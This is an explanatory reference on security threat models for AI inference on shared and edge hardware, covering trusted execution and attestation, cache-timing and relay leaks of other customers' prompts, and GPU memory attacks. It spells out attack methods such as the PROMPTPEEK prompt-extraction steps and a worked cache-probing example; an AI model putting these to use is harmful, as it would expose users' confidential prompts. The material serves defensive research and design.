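# Threat models for AI inference on shared and edge hardware: who is trusted, and how device ownership shifts risk

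## The parties to an inference request and what a threat model decides

Inference means running a trained AI model. A user supplies an input, and a computer combines it with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to produce an output. The user, the owner of the weights and the owner of the computer are often three different organisations, and each has something to keep secret from the others. A threat model specifies what a design protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. An attack is in scope if the design is meant to resist it and out of scope if the threat model explicitly excludes it.

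*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from the fact that the machine running a model needs full, unencrypted access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are very slow for large models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of model services, cite one such system that took about five minutes to generate each token (a word or fragment of a word) on a model with 7 billion weights. In practice, then, the same hardware holds both the user's data and the model owner's weights unencrypted, and the threat model has to specify how far each party trusts whoever controls that hardware.

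### One request, from the device to the model and back

Suppose a hospital doctor pastes a patient's history into an application that writes summaries. The text starts on the doctor's device, where anyone who controls the operating system can read or change it before encryption. The application developer's software then assembles the full prompt, adding standing instructions and perhaps retrieved documents, so the developer can read and alter everything in it. The writers of any retrieved documents can also plant their own instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. At this stage nobody has used the weights, and no KV cache exists.

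The prompt then crosses the internet encrypted. An eavesdropper cannot read the traffic but can still measure the length of its packets. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment on commercial assistants that streamed their answers one token per packet, so each packet's length revealed the token's length. A model trained on those lengths reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Some traffic also passes through a reseller or gateway, which decrypts it and can read it, change it, or send it to a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

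Ordinary encryption protects a prompt only until it reaches the inference provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider's gateway checks the account, counts tokens for billing and passes the prompt to the serving software. That software batches requests from different customers and keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text already processed so that they can be reused to answer faster. The cache is as sensitive as the prompt, since someone who can read it may be able to reconstruct the text. The provider's administrators can read or alter the prompt, the cache, the weights and the output. If the provider rents its servers, the cloud company that owns them can too, because the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, runs beneath everything the provider installs.

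A co-tenant, meaning another customer whose work runs on the same server, GPU or serving software, has no such view. But it can time its own requests, and an unusually fast reply may mean that someone else recently sent the same text. The answer returns along the same route, so everyone who could read the prompt can also read the answer.

### Parties, protected properties and levels of access

Pattern Labs and Anthropic count three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the software and hardware under AI systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) add the chip manufacturer, the owners of training data and the developers of third-party software. This reference uses six roles: the user, the model owner, the inference provider, the cloud provider, the co-tenant, and the device owner, meaning whoever lawfully possesses the hardware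 that runs the model. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a laboratory that serves its own model from its own data centre is the model owner, inference provider and device owner, so the user has only one party to trust or distrust.

Four properties need protecting. Secrecy of prompts and outputs matters mainly to the user, and secrecy of weights to the model owner. Availability means that the service keeps answering, at a bounded cost, even when someone tries to overload it. Integrity of the answer means that the user receives what the agreed model would have produced from that input. Zhou and colleagues give a precise version of integrity for a paid service. For every request x,

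D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε, and the bill equals π(τ(x)).

Here M\*(x) is the output distribution of the model in the contract, S(x) is the output distribution of whatever the provider actually runs, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, and π is the published price. A provider that secretly swaps in a smaller model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the token count breaks the second. A customer who sees only individual answers can't detect either. There is some evidence for this concern. The same review describes a mid-2024 audit of nine providers, in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models had output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. These differences don't establish motive, because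 a careless configuration can shift a distribution just as fraud can.

What an attacker can do to these properties depends first on position. The sections that follow use a four-step scale:

1. The attacker sends queries and reads the replies.
2. The attacker runs code on the same hardware.
3. The attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor.
4. The attacker has the machine in hand, and can attach probes or remove memory chips.

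The scale adapts four categories from Banerjee and colleagues but swaps the middle two. They rank a co-located attacker who reads hardware counters above one with administrator rights because the former is closer to the hardware. Ranking by control is more useful for questions of ownership, since an administrator can normally do whatever a co-tenant can and much more.

A threat model needs a separate assumption about how each party behaves, because a party's position doesn't determine its conduct. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees, while a malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. For example, an honest-but-curious administrator at level 3 reads the prompt out of memory. A malicious one can also replace the model, alter the prompt or return a false answer.

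### Trusted hardware and the attestation exchange

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary rented server, the TCB for the secrecy of a prompt includes the cloud provider's hypervisor and, in effect, the people who administer it. Operating systems were developed under that assumption. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao explain that kernel developers traditionally worried about attackers in user programs and, to a limited extent, about outsiders reaching the kernel through network or USB connections. Confidential computing adds other attack routes to this threat model, especially those available to the host that runs the virtual machine.

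A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operating system and administrator. The processor blocks outside access to the TEE's memory and disables debugging inside it. A TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, as with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Some recent GPUs can join a CVM. The trusted computing base (TCB) then shrinks to the chip, its firmware and the software inside the TEE, and no longer includes the hypervisor.

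A remote user cannot see any of this, so the hardware has to supply evidence. Attestation is a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the body that publishes internet standards, names three roles: an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that judges it, and a relying party that acts on the judgement. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. For a hospital's client software and a TEE in a data centre, the exchange runs roughly like this:

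1. The client sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
2. The TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside. The hardware signs a document containing the random number, the public key and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the loaded code.
3. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, and that the hash matches an approved build.
4. If both checks pass, the client encrypts the prompt with the public key. The host forwards a message that only the TEE can open. If either check fails, the client sends nothing.

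A TEE hides the prompt from the service provider only if the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a second arrangement in which the provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and then passes it to the TEE. This can still keep the weights secret, but the provider can read the prompt.

Attestation identifies the code that is running without showing that it is safe, so a program that copies every prompt to a log can pass. Someone has to read the source and confirm that the running binary came from it, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that other parties can reproduce and compare. Attestation also fails if the hardware's signing key leaks. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that the technology is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system"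 and points to a shortage of mature software that links attestation to the delivery of secrets. A customer also cannot enable confidential computing alone. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation.

### A hospital, one model and four places to run it

A hospital that wants to use a vendor's proprietary model on patient records could call it through the vendor's API, install it on rented cloud GPUs, run it on its own on-site servers, or put a small version on nurses' tablets. The table assumes that the vendor owns the servers behind its API and that nobody has yet set up a TEE.

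| Where the model runs | Who owns the hardware | Access level of each party | Whose secret is newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API | Vendor | Vendor 3 and 4; hospital 1; other customers 1 | The hospital's: patient data, to the vendor |
| Rented cloud GPUs | Cloud provider | Cloud provider 3 and 4; hospital 3 inside its own virtual machine; co-tenants 2; vendor none | The vendor's: weights, to the hospital and the cloud provider. Patient data now reaches the cloud provider |
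| Hospital's own servers | Hospital | Hospital 3 and 4; vendor none | The vendor's: weights, to a customer who can open the machine |
| Nurse's tablet | Hospital on paper, nurse in possession | Nurse 4; hospital 3 through its device-management software; a thief 4; vendor none | The vendor's: weights, to anyone holding a tablet. Also the hospital's: patient data stored on a lost one |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the vendor's position gets steadily worse, while the hospital's improves until the last row. With the API, the vendor releases only answers, and the hospital has to trust the vendor's promises about logs and retention. On rented GPUs, the vendor has handed over a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. A different outsider, instead of the vendor, now has access to the hospital's records.

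The same TEE protects different parties in different rows. On rented GPUs, the hospital would check the attestation to keep patient data from the cloud provider. On the hospital's own servers, the vendor would check it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, to keep them from the hospital, which has as much time with the machine as it likes. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from a working group on continuous attestation, says that adversaries often have physical access to embedded devices and treats this as a basic difference from the cloud. Banerjee and colleagues list what level 4 allows on such devices, including memory dumps, debug ports and cold-boot attacks, in which the attacker reads memory chips shortly after cutting the power.

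Moving the model from the vendor's API to the hospital's own servers also shifts the risks to integrity and availability. With the API, the vendor could change the model overnight or have an outage in the middle of a shift, and the hospital could do little about either. On its own servers, the hospital controls model changes and uptime, but the vendor can no longer be sure that the model running under its name is the one it shipped.

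### What changes when one attacker drops out

Two published designs for private inference show how much depends on a single assumption. Both are meant to hide a user's prompts from the cloud and a model's weights from the user.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system named Talaria. Its threat model has two parties, a client and a cloud that owns both the model and the hardware, and assumes both are honest-but-curious. The client controls a CVM in the cloud, which holds the prompt, the response and the KV cache and runs the steps that don't need the model's weights. The heavy multiplications run on the cloud's unprotected GPUs. To hide the prompt from those GPUs, the CVM adds a secret mask M to the matrix E that represents the text, and sends only E + M. The GPUs multiply this by the weights W and return EW + MW. The CVM then subtracts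 MW to recover EW.

The CVM has to know MW, the product of the mask M and the model's weights W, without knowing W. During setup, it sends the GPU a public matrix B and stores the product BW that the GPU returns. For each token, it draws a new secret matrix P and uses the mask M = PB, so MW is P times the stored product. In tests, attacks that had recovered more than 97.5% of prompt tokens from unprotected inference recovered 1.34% on average from protected inference, and the answers were bit-for-bit the same as without protection.

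A malicious cloud could make the GPU return EW + MW + Δ, where Δ is an error the cloud chooses. The CVM would subtract MW as before and get EW + Δ. It can't detect the change from the arithmetic, so the error passes into the answer. Huang and colleagues exclude this attacker from their threat model, along with side channels (leaks through timing, power or memory traffic), physical attacks, supply-chain compromise and denial of service. They argue that a cloud provider's business depends on customers' trust, which it would lose if anyone detected tampering. That is a fair reason to expect no crude sabotage, but a weaker one where detection is unlikely. The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints suggests that deviations in commercial services can go unnoticed until somebody runs a statistical test.

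The design may also leak information to the curious cloud, a threat it does cover. B has fewer rows than columns, which helps hide W from the client. But every mask PB then lies in the space spanned by the rows of B, and the cloud knows B. As the equations stand, the part of E outside that space reaches the GPU unmasked. How much text this would reveal depends on the size of B, but the exposure is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the masks look uniformly random to the cloud.

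*Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that three parties all distrust one another. The user does not trust the cloud provider or the model owner with prompts, the model owner does not trust the user or the cloud provider with weights, and the cloud provider trusts neither of them. Treating the model owner and the cloud provider as separate parties adds an attack that is missing from Talaria's two-party setting, in which the model owner's serving software might send the prompts back to the model owner. An ordinary TEE would not prevent this, because it would protect that software from inspection.

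Tyche nests one isolated area inside another. A small monitor, running at the machine's highest privilege, divides memory and processor cores among the areas. The cloud's hypervisor gets one area and the user's CVM gets a second. The serving software gets a third, inside the user's CVM, with memory that neither the user nor the cloud can read. Its only channel leads to the surrounding CVM, so it cannot send the user's prompts to anyone else. The model owner uses attestation to confirm that the weights will sit in exclusive memory, the user to confirm that the serving software has no other channel, and the cloud provider to confirm that it can still reclaim its machine. Ghosn and colleagues measured a 2% slowdown against ordinary Linux.

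| Attack | Talaria (honest-but-curious) | Tyche (mutual distrust) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reads prompts from memory | In scope | In scope |
| User tries to learn the weights | In scope | In scope |
| Cloud's software breaks the rules to tamper with the computation | Out of scope | In scope |
| Model owner's software leaks prompts | Does not arise as a separate threat | In scope |
| Side channels | Out of scope | Mostly left to add-on measures |
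| Probing the memory or the wiring | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud switches the machine off | Out of scope | Accepted as unavoidable |

Tyche covers more attackers, but it assumes that the hardware is sound and that nobody physically attacks it. Neither design would help the vendor whose model is stored on the nurse's tablet.

### Threat models on paper and in practice

Researchers choose these assumptions, and for years few checked them against real deployments. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in papers on six well-studied attacks. The attacks included model stealing, in which someone copies a model by querying it, and evasion, in which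 someone crafts an input that the model gets wrong.

All six were possible somewhere in the sample, but the papers often assumed the attacker had too much access. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs. The next most common, at 25.1%, gave outsiders no access to anything. Only 4.1% exposed both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% let an attacker query the model without having its weights.

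The papers' query budgets were further from what respondents allowed. Most of the 40 model-stealing papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Respondents tended to allow none (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (about 16%). Only about 12% allowed a number in the range the papers had studied most. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no measurable relation to how much access they gave.

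These figures are now a historical baseline. The recruiters did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and the sample leaned towards Europe and North America. The answers also describe what practitioners believed outsiders could reach, so they apply mostly to level 1 of the access scale and much less to cloud administrators or people with physical access to the hardware.

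Later work is smaller or indirect. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) again draws on interviews with professionals, following an older study of 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods designed for generative AI to one small company's email-processing system, then surveyed seven of its developers. The methods found different threats and gave limited support for supply-chain and human-centred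 risks. These findings are at best suggestive because they come from one system and seven respondents.

Part of the apparent gap may come from what companies publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that firms have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to describe how, so the literature can omit defences that are in use. That would not explain the imbalance that Zhou and colleagues found in work on the provider. The provider or an intermediary is the adversary in 20 of the 50 defences they coded, but in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies, and only two of those six examine providers that misreport what they serve.

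## Customers sharing a prompt cache

Two customers of the same API often send their prompts to the same serving software, on hardware that the inference provider owns or rents. Both trust the provider with their text. The attacker is one of the customers and has access level 1, meaning a paid account that lets them send prompts, read the replies and time them. The threat model covers only a side channel in prefix caching, an optimisation that saves providers a great deal of computation. It leaves out malicious provider staff, break-ins to the servers and leaks between separate programs on one GPU.

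### Why a repeated prompt is faster

For each token of a prompt, every layer of a language model computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The model then combines information across tokens by attention. Token i compares its own query vector q with the keys of all tokens up to and including itself, and takes a weighted average of their values:

output(i) = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), summed over j ≤ i, where w(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

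and d is the length of the vectors. Since the sum stops at i, later text has no effect on earlier tokens. The keys and values for the first thousand tokens of a prompt are therefore the same whatever comes next. The KV cache stores them so that the model need not recompute them for every word it writes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, illustrate the rule with "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging", which have identical entries for "I enjoy". The two instances of "do" in "How do you do?" have different entries, because different text precedes each.

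Prefix caching keeps these entries after the answer is finished and reuses them when a later request opens with exactly the same tokens. If a prompt has n tokens and the first m are in the cache, the server has to process only the rest. The time to the first token of the reply is then roughly

T ≈ a + b(n − m) + noise,

where a covers the network and the queue, and b is the processing time per token. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide from the developer of ChatGPT, puts the saving at up to 80% of the time to first token and up to 90% of the input cost.

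A fast reply gives away another customer's prompt more clearly when the time gap between cache hits and misses is larger. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that this gap grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and shrank on faster GPUs. It disappeared on a busy server, where queueing caused most of the delay.

### A worked example with invented timings

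Suppose a software company obtains what looks like a rival's confidential template, 3,000 tokens of instructions for summarising hospital notes, and wants to know whether the rival uses the template. Both companies are customers of a provider whose cache is shared across all accounts and deletes an entry five minutes after its last use. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company first calibrates by sending fresh random texts of the same length as the template. These miss the cache and take 400 ms on average. Resending each text right away produces hits, which take 340 ms on average. Both sets of timings have a standard deviation of 60 ms, as large as the gap between the averages. With a cut-off at 370 ms, one probe of the template would give the wrong answer almost a third of the time.

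An attacker can distinguish cache hits from misses more reliably by averaging the timings of several probes. If the mean timings for hits and misses differ by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of error after n independent probes is Φ(−Δ√n / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Probes | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
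| 1 | 60 ms | 31% |
| 4 | 30 ms | 16% |
| 16 | 15 ms | 2.3% |

Each probe also writes the template into the cache, so a second probe a moment later would hit the company's own entry. The company therefore waits ten minutes between probes, long enough for the entry to expire and the next probe to miss if nobody else is using the template. If the rival's software sends a request every minute or so, the entry stays in the cache and every probe hits. The average over 16 probes in two and a half hours is 343 ms, which means someone else is using the template. The timings don't identify the customer, but a customer using a template that contains the rival's product name is almost certainly the rival.

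### What an audit of commercial APIs found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues looked for this signal at 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They controlled both the victim's account and the attacker's. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent one that shared its first 95%. They sent fresh random prompts to collect cache misses. They limited each reply to one token, so the total response time equalled the time to first token.

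They gathered 250 timings of each kind and compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of replies that arrived within time t. Without caching, the curves should differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only where the probability of so large a gap by chance was below 10⁻⁸, with a stricter threshold where they ran several tests. A test cost less than nine dollars.

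Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache across unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors, and the researchers found no such sharing for the two companies' chat models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. The researchers notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing across organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

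The audit could have missed some caching. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits that the timings didn't reveal, although DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user. A significant difference over 250 samples also doesn't mean that an attacker can tell whether a single reply was a cache hit. The average precision for single replies was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 by chance, and it fell towards chance for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

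### Who shares a cache in late 2026

The largest providers no longer share caches between unrelated direct customers. OpenAI shares them only within an organisation, according to its *Prompt Caching 101*. Anthropic used to share caches across an organisation but now shares them only within a workspace, a subdivision that the customer sets up. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that caches are still shared across the organisation for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, however, describes a narrower boundary, in which each cache is unique to a single project.

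| Service | Who can reuse a cached prefix |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Members of one organisation |
| Anthropic's own API | Members of one workspace |
| Claude on Google Cloud | One project, according to Google Cloud; one organisation, according to Sun and colleagues |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account or organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| vLLM, open-source serving software | Everyone on the server, unless the operator separates them |

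vLLM's developers added the option to separate users after a public vulnerability report in 2025 (CVE-2025-46570). The operator attaches a secret value, called a salt, to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share entries. A company that runs vLLM for several clients and leaves this off still has the problem that Gu and colleagues found in 2024.

An organisation-wide cache also exposes colleagues to one another. For example, a curious employee with a key to the same account could probe the cache for a redundancy plan that the chief executive is drafting. The employee doesn't need to time the responses, because OpenAI includes the number of cached tokens in each one. Employees may also now have longer to probe. Pennas and colleagues list a lifetime of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI's cache entries, but a customer complains in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Prompt caching returns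 cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, that the default has become 24 hours.

The more serious gap involves relays, services that resell access to many models through one account. OpenAI can see all of a relay's customers as members of one organisation. Sun and colleagues tested this with four requests from two customers behind one OpenAI key. Customer A sent a long random text, customer B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent something unrelated. The cached-token counts were 0, 1408, 1408 and 0. B's first request therefore reused what A had sent, and the zero for B's unrelated text rules out a cache that reports hits for everything. All five open-source gateways they ran produced this pattern, and none assigned customers separate provider keys by default.

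They found the same leak on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. On one route, the leak crossed between accounts in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the provider key, and in none when each customer used their own. Of 28 popular models, 12 showed at least one leak, and those 12 accounted for 33.7% of the token volume in the sample. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test four. The researchers used only one pair of accounts, so the results don't show what share of real traffic is exposed.

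Careful configuration would not fully solve the problem for a big relay. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI doesn't let users create additional organisations themselves. A relay with thousands of customers and one Anthropic organisation has to put some customers in the same cache.

### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

The attacker in the worked example already had the text. Recovering unknown text is much harder, and Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice. Their idea was to extend a known opening one token at a time, keeping whichever continuation was in the cache. But one wrong token makes every later guess useless, and they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They also could not repeat a measurement, because the first attempt had put the guess into the cache.

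If an attacker could overcome these problems, guessing one position at a time would take far fewer guesses. With c options at each of L positions, guessing the whole string at once could take up to c^L guesses, while guessing with feedback at each position takes at most c × L.

Wu and colleagues got that feedback from the order of replies. Their attack, PROMPTPEEK, targets SGLang, another open-source serving system, which by default serves queued requests with the longest cached match first. Suppose the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are" from a prompt that continues "an IT expert". The attack then runs as follows:

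1. A language model on the attacker's own machine suggests next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a batch of identical filler requests with an unlikely ending ("Imagine you are %"), then the guesses, then more filler. The first filler requests to run put that ending into the cache, so the rest all match four tokens.
3. The correct guess, "an", also matches four tokens, thanks to the victim's entry, and keeps its place between the two batches of filler. The wrong guesses match only three and drop to the back.

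The attacker had no special access to the server, but did need to know its scheduling rule and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In the experiments, the attacker also generated guesses with the same model that the victim was using. Wu and colleagues tested three levels of prior knowledge on 1,333 prompts:

| What the attacker knows | What the attack recovers | Reported success | Average share of text recovered |
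|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template | What the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input and the model's output | The template | 98% | 91% |

"Success" here includes partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered 1,075 of the 1,333 prompts in full. It did worst on 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, because their odd symbols and typos were hard to predict. It recovered 56 of these in full and 102 in part, and failed on 22.

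The attack needed far fewer guesses when the attacker knew the template. With a template for calculating body-mass index, for example, the attacker recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. That count excludes the filler requests, which the attacker must send in batches larger than the server's limit of 16 simultaneous requests.

All of this took place on one GPU in a laboratory. Recovery began to decline above about 200 simulated users, as other users' requests displaced the target from memory. In a public cloud, a probe may also reach a different machine from the one that handled the victim's prompt. OpenAI, for example, routes requests by organisation and by a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens, according to *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a post on its forum.

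The best evidence from a production service covers only a narrow case. Through one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues recovered an eight-word sequence they had planted, using cached-token counts instead of timings. Each word was one of four known options, so the attack needed 32 comparisons to identify one of 65,536 possible sequences. With checks to exclude the attacker's own cache entries, this took 258 requests. The researchers estimate that 2,048 options per word would take 98,370 requests. Two runs with eight options per word stopped before finishing, and the researchers found no stable production setting for extracting arbitrary text.

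Long secret prompts on the big commercial APIs are largely safe from guessing if they are free text, but much less so if they are built from known templates, for two reasons. First, providers often cache only prompts above a minimum size, 1,024 tokens in OpenAI's case, and an attacker has to match all of that before learning anything. Public templates can supply those tokens. Sun and colleagues collected 17 standing prompts from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and every one exceeded 1,024 tokens before the user's own text began. Second, an attacker who knows the template has to guess only the few blanks in it, and a blank for one of 500 drug names takes at most 500 guesses.

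Even then, the attacker needs a signal fine enough to distinguish one guess from the next. Many services count cached tokens in blocks, so a correct guess shows up only if it completes a block. In a test on 192 word positions, Sun and colleagues identified the right word at all of them when the count increased by single tokens, but at only 16 or 17 when it increased in steps of eight. An attacker doesn't need this precision to confirm that a complete, known document is in the cache, and that attack is the more realistic threat.

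### What the defences cost

Giving each account its own cache removes the leak between customers. Gu and colleagues expected this to have little effect on performance because different users would rarely send prompts with long matching openings. That assumption looks less plausible now that so many applications and agents start every request with the same long instructions. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that per-user caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

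Separating customers can raise the bill much more than the delay. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests behind public agent templates and modelled the token charges. Fully separating customers cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the verified public template and separating customers from the first private token added 1.7% to 2.5%. This seems the best compromise, but it needs a cache that enforces the separation. vLLM can do this with its salt, but none of the commercial providers in the study offered customers an equivalent.

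Adding random delays is a weaker defence, because an attacker can average them out. In the worked example, doubling the noise would raise the number of probes needed for the same accuracy from 16 to 64. A provider could instead delay every cache hit until a miss would have arrived. This removes the timing difference and still saves GPU work, but customers lose the speed-up, which is up to 80% according to OpenAI. Neither measure helps much if the response or the bill also shows how many tokens came from the cache.

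Other designs restrict sharing only where it looks risky. In CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, each cache entry records which customer created it. When a second customer reuses an entry, the system flags it and stops other customers from reusing the first customer's cached text beyond that point. For example, customers can still share a common template, but not the names that follow it. CacheSolidarity gave up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than per-user caches. However, it doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right. In simulations on four public datasets, this applied to between 1.5% and 5% of prompts.

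SafeKV, the system proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, uses a classifier to keep sensitive text out of the shared cache, so its protection depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Mirage* (2026) raises the further objection that a prefix marked as sensitive still has to be recomputed for the ordinary users who share it.

These defences all assume that the serving software works as intended. In 2023, a bug in a caching system showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, without any timing attack. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the serving software may be compromised. They used a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to make it read the first user's KV cache when answering everyone else. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves by name, and the model greeted both as Alice.

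GIFT prevents this by tracking whose data each region of GPU memory holds. The serving software handles prompts only in encrypted form, with a separate key for each user. A small trusted monitor decrypts them on the way to the GPU and checks every operation before it runs, using rules prepared in advance for 29 families of GPU programs. The monitor blocks any operation that would mix two users' data, and it encrypts each result with its owner's key on the way out. Throughput fell by at most 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on DistServe, another serving system. A variant, GIFT-CC, adds TEEs to protect against the cloud provider as well.

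GIFT's threat model excludes side channels, so these figures don't measure the overhead of fixing the timing leak. Its ownership rule appears to stop customers from reusing each other's cache entries, which would close the leak but also lose the savings from sharing. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

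## Customers sharing a GPU

An inference provider often rents its GPUs from a cloud provider, whose other customers may run their own programs on the same machine. The attacker is one of those customers. It has access level 2, so it can run code of its choice on the shared hardware but doesn't control the operating system or hypervisor. Everyone trusts the cloud provider, which owns the hardware. Dishonest cloud staff, physical attacks and the cache timing described above are out of scope. The attacker can threaten the weights, the integrity of answers and the secrecy of prompts.

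### Four ways to share

In time-slicing, a GPU switches rapidly between programs. Each program can access only the memory listed in its page table, a lookup table that translates the program's addresses into physical locations. But data from different programs can be stored side by side in the same memory chips.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven partitions. Each partition has its own compute units, part of the cache and memory controllers, so two customers' data never share a memory bank.

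A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the host. All containers on a host share its operating-system kernel, even if each has its own GPU. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach other customers.

Finally, a cloud provider can rent a whole GPU to one customer at a time. Isolation then depends on what the provider clears between customers.

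| Way of sharing | What separates the customers | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Page tables | Memory chips, cache, driver |
| MIG | Separate compute units, cache and memory controllers | Firmware, the link to the host |
| Containers on one host | Restrictions enforced by the host's kernel | The kernel and the software that starts containers |
| Whole GPUs in succession | Time, and the provider's cleaning | Anything the provider fails to clear, including firmware |

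### Memory left over from the last program

GPUs have a small, fast scratch area called local memory, which groups of threads use during a calculation. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this area between programs. Their attack, LeftoverLocals, used a short program that reserved local memory and copied out whatever was already there.

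On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the leak came to about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a program. When the victim was running a language model with 7 billion weights, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector h by an output matrix W to score every possible next token:

scores = W · h

The vector h is small enough to pass through local memory. If the victim uses a public model, the attacker already has W and can repeat the multiplication to find each token. If the model were secret, the same vectors would leak but be much harder to decode.

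The fix is to clear local memory before another program can use it. Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, Apple fixed its newest chips, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side. Sorensen and Khlaaf found no leak on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. Since NVIDIA supplies most of the GPUs in large clouds, LeftoverLocals mattered more for phones, laptops and AMD servers than for typical commercial inference.

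### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If it opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers had used it against ordinary computer memory for a decade. Page tables don't prevent the attack, because the attacker never accesses the victim's row.

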